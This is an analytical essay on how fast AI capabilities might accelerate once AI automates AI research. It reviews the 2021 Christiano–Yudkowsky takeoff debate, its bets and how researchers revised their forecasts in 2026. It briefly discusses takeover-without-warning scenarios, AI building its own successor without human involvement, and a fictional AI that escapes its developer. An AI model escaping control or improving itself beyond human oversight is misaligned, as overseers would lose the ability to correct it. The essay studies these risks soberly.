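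Experiments could separate them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing to its research teams, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model improves research, and tests of new methods at several scales. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

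Doubling the labour would probably be too small a test. With equal weights, it raises research input by 33% if ρ is −1 and 41% if ρ is 0, and a manager could hardly notice the difference. With ten times the labour, the increases are 80% and 220%. AI agents make a test of that size possible for the first time.

The table lists results that would favour each view.

| Observation | If the loop can sustain itself | If it will stall |
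|---|---|---|
| A team gets ten times the labour and no extra chips | Progress becomes about three times as fast | Progress becomes less than twice as fast |
| A lab keeps improving efficiency on a fixed number of chips | Each doubling takes less time | Each doubling takes more time |
| Researchers test methods found with small models on large ones | Most still work | Many stop working |
| Models gain another point on the ECI | Research productivity rises by at least 15% | It rises by 9% or less |

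### From months to no explosion

The table compares the speeds that follow from different assumptions. In the last three rows, AI has just automated all research, and the first doubling of software takes a month.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Chips and labour are poor substitutes (ρ = −1) | Research input never more than doubles |
| They are somewhat better substitutes (ρ = −0.2) | Research input rises at most about 30-fold |
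| r = 0.7, with no duplicated work | Software improves about 30-fold in ten months, more and more slowly |
| r = 1.2, with λ = 0.6 | The pace doubles after about seven months |
| r = 3, with no duplicated work | Software doubles in under five days after about ten weeks |

A takeover without warning would require something close to the last row. At 65 times the normal pace, five years of progress would take four weeks. If software normally doubles every six months and accounts for half of progress, it would have to double about every 34 hours to reach that pace. With r = 3, software would be doubling that fast within three months of full automation. With r = 1.2, it would take about 14 months and a 10^13-fold improvement in software, which might be more than is possible.

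These periods also begin only when AI can do all of the research, which no system could do in autumn 2026. Davidson and Houlden ran another version of the simulation, in which AI's contribution grew over five years before full automation. With more optimistic assumptions about r and the limits of software, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from 18% to 32%. Such an explosion would be very fast, but the lab would have seen its research speed up for years beforehand. Outsiders might not notice this speedup if the lab kept its best models and progress measurements secret.

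## How did the predictions of the 2021 takeoff debates turn out?

If a lab's research sped up for years before AI could do all of it, that would fit what Paul Christiano predicted in 2021. That autumn he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about takeoff speeds. They looked for predictions to bet on and found one clear bet, on a mathematics competition, which Yudkowsky won. Events have begun to test some of their other predictions, and on most of these the evidence so far favours Christiano. His main prediction, about economic growth, remains untested.

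Yudkowsky and Christiano began on 14 September by discussing Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to. Ajeya Cotra joined them the following week and tried to pin down where they disagreed. In November, Ngo, Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also held a follow-up discussion, with comments from the researcher Carl Shulman.

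### Christiano: weaker versions come first

Christiano applied his argument about slightly worse predecessors to self-improvement. He argued that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He told Cotra and Yudkowsky that the time an AI would need for this might halve every year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would come 13 years before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier.

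Christiano also expected investors to see powerful AI coming and spend trillions of dollars on it. In a crowded field, competitors have already made the easy improvements, so nobody gets far ahead. He thought large jumps mostly happen where few people are working, and gave the board game Go as an example. By his estimate, DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so at that rate the improvement would have taken 16 years instead of about five. He attributed the jump to a large, well-funded team entering a field that had attracted little investment.

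Christiano also expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make the whole field move twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would take only a year in total.

### Yudkowsky: thresholds and neglected ideas

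Yudkowsky argued that a technology with most of the right ideas doesn't necessarily have most of the effect. For example, nobody had built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless.

In his November discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he thought investors could easily miss the research that mattered. He imagined a prehistoric investor who wanted fast runners. The investor would have backed cheetahs and ignored humans, who only became faster once they could build vehicles. Christiano replied that an AI doesn't have to be the best robot to attract money, because a mediocre AI that helps people design robots, or better AI, would already be very valuable. The labs' heavy spending on coding agents supports Christiano's argument.

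Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a different objection in the follow-up with Christiano and colleagues. He didn't see why the modest effects of most past inventions should be much evidence about whether an efficient algorithm for human-level science exists.

Yudkowsky also distrusted smooth curves drawn after the fact. Expert forecasters had given AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When Christiano later produced a trend for Go, Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. But his own best guess was that AlphaGo's successors were about ten years ahead of the trend.

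### Why it was so hard to find a bet

Both men predicted the near future mainly by extending current trends, so they often agreed about it. For instance, when they discussed what machine translation would be like in 2024, both thought very good translation was within reach. They differed more on whether the improvement would come from Google or from somewhere unexpected.

Yudkowsky expected some trends to break sharply upward but did not know which ones. He said he could not have picked Go as one of them in 2015, so he would have needed to bet on a whole collection of them. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity, including test scores, wages and coding-tool revenue. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky said events kept surprising people like Christiano but would not name the next surprise.

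Christiano gave Yudkowsky an example of how a collection of bets could work. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none of them happens, the result is 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's numbers:

(0.95 ÷ 0.80)^5 = 2.4

If exactly one happens, the result is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers. Even five such questions would therefore give only modest evidence either way, and the two men never agreed on a list of questions.

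Betting on economic growth was difficult for a different reason. Christiano could win a bet on fast growth as soon as it happened, but Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary until the world ended, when nobody could pay him. Christiano suggested a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. For Yudkowsky to win, they would have had to decide shortly before the world ended that there was no time left for four such years.

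### The dispute over EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky thought a new result was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had reached a higher score but had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many.

The discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky soon reduced the gap. Shah noted that EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 times the previous best on the same small amount of data. Yudkowsky replied that the better measure was how much more data the older method would need to match it. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the older method would need roughly four times as much. Christiano guessed that earlier methods had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain would be close to the usual pace. He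 also thought few people had been working on this problem.

Karnofsky asked why the argument had not stopped once the estimated improvement fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said he had first expected a 10- to 100-fold improvement, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view. DeepMind then published similar results, which made it less likely that a small outside group had overtaken DeepMind. Yudkowsky conceded the point, saying "you win a Bayes point".

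The episode is a small success for Christiano, who was right to doubt the apparent jump. It is weak evidence about takeoff, because he would have put the probability of a real jump of this kind at perhaps 10%. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that if DeepMind could neglect a useful idea for two years, the whole industry might neglect the one that leads to superintelligence.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems. A gold medal usually requires about five complete solutions. In November 2021, Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky learned that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for a similar achievement was 8%, and said his own figure was at least twice that.

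Christiano then looked at past contests and found that four solutions had sometimes been enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8% and gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6 in most years. He published the final terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky were betting for credit as forecasters, not for money.

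In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky therefore won his bet with Christiano, who confirmed the result.

The evidence from the bet is the ratio of their probabilities:

16% ÷ 8% = 2

A ratio of two is one bit of evidence. A reader who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky odds of two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or 1.1, in Christiano's favor, and trust in him would have risen from 50% to only 52%. The change would have been small because both men thought an AI gold was unlikely.

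Yudkowsky won the bet because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's, but others forecast better than both. One reader of the bet gave AI a 30% chance of succeeding, which scored almost one bit better than Yudkowsky's forecast and almost two bits better than Christiano's.

### What the gold medals showed about ability

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models won their medals mostly because they were lucky with the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of every problem. A normal contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, while problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

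AI had already solved harder problems. By May 2025, a Google model had solved one rated 30 for difficulty from an American contest, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI therefore considers the medals mainly a gain in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved.

AI had four chances to win gold, from 2022 to 2025, and Christiano had thought that one of those contests would probably have unusually easy problems. Such luck makes the medals a noisy test of ability, but it doesn't change the result of the bet, because both men could account for it when they chose their probabilities. AI has since solved famous open problems, which are far better evidence of its mathematical ability than Olympiad medals.

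### Short timelines or a fast takeoff?

An early gold medal, like other progress that outpaces forecasts, is mainly a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Suppose early gold is three times as likely if powerful AI is close as if it is far away, whether the takeoff is fast or slow. The medals would then triple the odds that powerful AI is close, but they wouldn't change the odds of a fast takeoff unless a fast takeoff is more likely when powerful AI comes soon.

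The way AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad also looks more like Christiano's model than Yudkowsky's, because weaker systems came first and no company had a large lead. In 2024, a Google effort that included AlphaProof solved four of the six problems. In 2025, models from two companies each solved five.

Christiano's statement from before the contest supports the opposite reading. He wrote that losing might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change multiplies the odds by 2.3 and the second by 2, so he expected to learn at least as much about takeoff as about timelines. He reasoned that an early gold would show that progress depends on how hard people try rather than on slow, smooth gains from larger models. If a determined effort can take AI past expert level sooner than the trends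 suggest, a similar effort might do the same for AI research.

This is a good reason for some increase. But Christiano wrote that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result fits that description. He added that the bet would provide little evidence about progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. The medals are therefore better evidence for short timelines than for a fast takeoff.

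### The other predictions

The table compares other predictions from the conversations with the evidence up to December 2026. "Leaning" means the evidence favours one side but could still change.

| Subject | Predictions in 2021 | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Christiano expected trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said projects above $50 billion would weakly favour Christiano. | Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and has commitments of about $895 billion. | Settled for Christiano at the $50 billion level |
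| Competition | Christiano expected a crowded field. Yudkowsky thought a neglected project could jump ahead. | The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since early 2024. | Leaning Christiano |
| Coding | Christiano expected assistants to become useful gradually. Yudkowsky thought they might stagnate or leap ahead. | Success rates have risen over several years, and AI writes most of the code at leading labs. | Leaning Christiano |
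| AI research | Christiano expected AI to double the pace of research before it could do everything alone. | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. | Leaning Christiano |
| Breaks in trends | Cotra said sharp upward breaks on tests would favour Yudkowsky. | Progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. | Leaning Yudkowsky |
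| Passing human level | Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range faster in each new field. Christiano expected this to take years, not decades. | In mathematics, AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in about two and a half years. | Fits both |
| Economic growth | Christiano expected world output to double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky did not. | Neither doubling has happened. | Open |
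| Warning before transformation | Christiano expected the world to look strange first. Yudkowsky expected unease but little useful response. | Voters are rejecting data centres and labs have briefly slowed some training, but development continues. | Open |

Yudkowsky gave Christiano and Cotra a second marker for investment, at $10 trillion. He thought that much spending might be about 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Today's commitments are well above the lower marker but far below the higher one. He also told Christiano that the industry could spend a trillion dollars and the decisive system could still come from a neglected project. The investment boom is therefore stronger evidence that Christiano understood the industry than that a sudden takeoff is impossible.

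Christiano's guesses were less accurate when he gave numbers. He suggested that OpenAI's early coding model Codex might start at under $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Even starting from the full $10 million in 2021, revenue would reach only $320 million in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so its coding revenue would exceed his figure even if it were only 1% of that total. He also expected Nvidia to lose ground to other companies that benefit from AI, but it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Yudkowsky had declined to make a prediction about Nvidia, so Christiano's mistake doesn't show that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster.

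The predictions that favour Christiano are not independent, because investment, competition and better coding tools are all parts of one boom. Together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. If the boom was twice as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, it cancels the one bit of evidence that the Olympiad result gave Yudkowsky. METR's estimate is more relevant to takeoff, because Christiano described that milestone in advance and Yudkowsky doubted that it was meaningful. However, the estimate is still uncertain and covers only one company. If Christiano's example is right, the next doubling should take about six months, so 2027 should provide a much better test.

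### Bets on economic growth

World output will test Christiano's prediction only if AI begins to transform the economy, because ordinary growth fits both views. A public bet made in August 2026 could provide an earlier sign. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records its terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on very fast growth in the United States by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

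MacAskill's side wins if real output per person, counting only humans, is in any quarter at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Growth is measured from the earlier peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. At these stakes, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below that.

Growth of 15% a year would double output per person in about five years, which is close to the pace in Christiano's definition. But the bet requires only one such year in one country. A win for MacAskill's side while people still control the economy would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that growth would stay ordinary until the end. It would not show that the rest of the takeoff would be slow, since a one-year doubling could soon follow.

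A win for Moll's side would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that powerful AI is taking longer to arrive, that companies are slow to use it, or that regulation is limiting its effects, as Yudkowsky expects. If a sudden takeover happened before 2033 without a period of fast growth, Yudkowsky would have been right about growth, but nobody would be left to settle the bet, a problem that Christiano and Yudkowsky could not solve either.

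## How have researchers changed their views?

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2021 that takeoff would be slow, now thinks superintelligence could be a year away. Many other researchers also shortened their forecasts in 2026, mostly because AI had become more useful for AI research. Most of these changes are about when powerful AI will arrive, and fewer are about how fast it will improve afterward. Hardly anyone has come to think that a small project could gain a decisive lead on its own.

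### Christiano's shorter forecast

In early 2022 Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. In a March 2026 statement quoted in Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he wrote that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and that he saw enough signs to think "a relatively fast takeoff" could start very soon.

By November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). His earlier estimate of 25% over 18 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 1.6% a year. The new figure is roughly 20 times as high, even though superintelligence is a more demanding milestone. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reasons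 included hundreds of mathematics results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

His view of how a takeoff unfolds may hardly have changed. In his 2021 example, everything after the first doubling of research speed took only a year. Someone who believed this and then accepted METR's estimate would expect superintelligence about a year later. He mainly learned from the new evidence that the process may already have started.

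Christiano does not expect the leading lab's advantage to be secure. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks better security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. With security this weak, a lab's lead could be decisive only if the lab used it before anyone stole its methods.

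### Before 2026: fewer expected a jump

Some researchers had earlier moved away from the sudden scenario. Byrnes said that most safety researchers had dismissed the classic version of it. His claim is more credible because he disagrees with them, but it is his impression and not based on a survey.

Ryan Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. That month, he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened (Greenblatt, 2025). The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress was roughly 50% faster. But GPT-5's horizon was still almost two doublings, or eight months, short of eight hours.

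Labs had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt saw no very large jump in capabilities. This was a fair test of whether a large enough increase in training would produce such a jump, and the result is evidence for gradual progress. It did not test what happens once AI does much of the research.

### The reversal over coding agents

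Opinions about timing then changed within weeks. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, prepared a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, but it was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

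In July 2026 Wiblin said the year's evidence had brought his forecast forward by about a year. He had been surprised by how early agents became useful, how fast revenue grew and how much Anthropic said AI was speeding up its work. He also withdrew his January argument that more than half of 2025's gains might have come from letting models use more computing per question, which would make AI steadily more expensive. A later analysis by Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful AI attempt had stayed near 3% of the cost of having a person do the task, even as the tasks got longer.

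Wiblin changed his mind much less about speed. He still saw a very real chance of a slower takeoff lasting until the mid-2030s, because models remained poor at messy work such as running a shop. He also said nobody knew whether a company that replaced all its researchers with AI would progress only twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast.

### Clark and Cotra

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He said he held this view reluctantly, and he based it on public evidence. For example, on a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a test of improving small language models after pretraining, AI agents scored 25–28%, about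 half the human score of 51%.

Clark's main doubt was whether AI could be original. He cited a project in which a Google model attempted about 700 open mathematics problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians found interesting. The hundreds of results that OpenAI posted that October weaken this doubt for mathematics, but less so for AI research, where good ideas are harder to check. Clark thought that even uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly, so his 60% forecast is for automation, not an explosion.

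Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast for time horizons proved too low within months. By spring, according to Clark, she thought it wasn't unreasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached about 12 hours. Reaching 100 hours by December would take three doublings in ten months, which is close to METR's recent trend. Nobody can say with confidence whether models reached 100 hours, because METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

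In November, Cotra changed her views on speed as well as timing. She wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR measured a faster pace but not one that keeps rising, so its result doesn't establish that the acceleration compounds.

### The AI 2027 forecasters

The most detailed record of changing forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The table uses two of their milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

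| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later | The research behind the scenario |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Faster growth in time horizons, and the quality of Opus 4.6 |
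| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered this a worse guide. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is slower than they had imagined but still fast compared with most forecasts.

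The April revision involved judgement as well as data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people disagreed so strongly about how to extend the time-horizon trend that it could support vastly different predictions, and that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

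The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By that estimate, the speedup came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This implies a gap of only months between automating AI research and automating almost everything else people do on computers.

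When an observation is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3 times. The forecasters' simpler methods also gave a wide range of dates for the superhuman researcher, from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched a speedup of 1.7 times in November, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May. A forecast that changes this much with one measurement is unstable, though the group deserves credit for letting anyone follow each change.

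### The Cambridge paper

Twenty-two people, the broadest group to take an intelligence explosion seriously in 2026, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper, from the University of Cambridge's programme on AI science and policy, defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

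Some researchers estimate that, once AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They then consider what might limit this workforce.

| Obstacle | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Ideas become harder to find | Probably would not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited |
| Chips for experiments | Mixed evidence; could prevent one if experiments have to grow with the largest models |
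| Training data | Varies by field, and is less of a problem where computers can check results |
| Tasks that AI cannot do | Need not prevent one if automation advances quickly enough |
| Slow processes, such as three-month training runs | No direct evidence |

Their most quoted figure is based on r, the returns to research, for which they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

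Most of that acceleration would come late. If progress starts at today's pace and follows the standard growth model with a constant r, it would be less than twice as fast after nine months. The full 18 months would bring a little under four years of ordinary progress. This is far faster than anything so far, but the developer would have warning. The paper also says that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

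On the concentration of power, they warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. GovAI, a research organisation where several of the authors work, published a summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, that extends the warning to companies and branches of government. But the paper also says that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

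A joint paper does not show which of its authors changed their minds. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, for instance, had already argued in 2025 that a software explosion was possible. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in a post on 3 October that the idea was old but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

### People who moved less

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, about two years after the debate. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the situation called for serious planning.

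Patel has partly changed his view. He had argued for a year and a half that models were less productive than they looked because they were poor at learning on the job. He still thinks so, but he wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Others remain sceptical. In September the futurist Ramez Naam published a case against self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), after a long private debate with the economics blogger Noah Smith.

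The huge cost of modern training has not reassured Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional system that escapes belongs to a large company with a great many chips, which answers the objection that a basement team could never afford the training. They argue that developers grow a model through training without understanding what goes on inside it, so even a bigger budget would not let developers predict when it will become dangerous. Their argument is mainly about control and is not a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

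### The split between labs and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were in academia, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself.

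The researchers disagreed about how hard it would be. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise a field-changing idea in advance, which makes it difficult to train a model to have one. In 11 interviews, researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

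The split has several possible explanations. Lab staff said they had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. They also said strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs, so the labs' optimism may come partly from whom they hire. More sceptical participants added that companies have to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, as some feared colleagues would think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion.

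Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about whether labs would release models that could do AI research, half expected labs to keep them private and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly thought that selling such a model would help competitors. Three participants doubted that secrecy would work for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other labs make the same discoveries.

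The sample probably overstates how seriously the field takes the idea. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to be interviewed. They found some people by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before the coding agents of late 2025, so they only provide a baseline for the changes of 2026.

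### Why the same data leave experts apart

At the July 2025 workshop in Washington, participants often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas. The table applies each one to METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

| Picture of automation | What the doubling would mean | What should happen next |
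|---|---|---|
| Explosion: AI does more and more of the work, and the gains compound | The process has begun | The next doubling comes sooner |
| Fizzle: AI does more and more of the work, but each gain leads to a smaller one | A temporary boost | The pace levels off or falls |
| Bottleneck: some essential work resists automation | The easy parts are now fast | The pace approaches a ceiling |
| Expanding work: progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | People with AI achieve more | The pace may rise, but people stay central |

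All four pictures allow for a doubling, so a doubling doesn't show which is right. A second doubling within months would be strong evidence against the fizzle and would raise the limit that a bottleneck could place on progress. The fourth picture needs a different test. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether, as AI automates researchers' old tasks, they keep taking on new ones that it cannot do.

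Workshop participants also disagreed about what an automated AI researcher could do outside AI. Some thought such a system would obviously be good at most things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in fields such as biology or manufacturing. People who agree that AI research will speed up enormously can therefore still disagree about whether the rest of the world will have time to react.

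### Who publishes an update

Lab employees see evidence that outsiders don't, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors may pay more for a company whose product they expect to improve itself soon. This is a reason to be cautious about Clark's forecast, although he gave evidence that anyone can check. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for Christiano's view. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, and he wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

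The November 2026 updates also share much of their evidence. Cotra, Christiano and the AI 2027 forecasters all relied on METR's assessment. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had shortened them further. The number of people who found METR's assessment persuasive therefore adds very little evidence beyond the assessment itself.

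Some researchers who shortened their timelines may have been reacting partly to older evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many should have done so months earlier, when the labs first described their internal progress. He also worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

Researchers whose views have changed are more likely to write about them. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers come to expect a faster takeoff, five come to expect a slower one and 75 don't change their views. If everyone who changed their view publishes a statement, but only five of the other 75 do, readers will see 30 statements. Two thirds of those will report a shift towards expecting a faster takeoff, although only a fifth of the researchers shifted that way.
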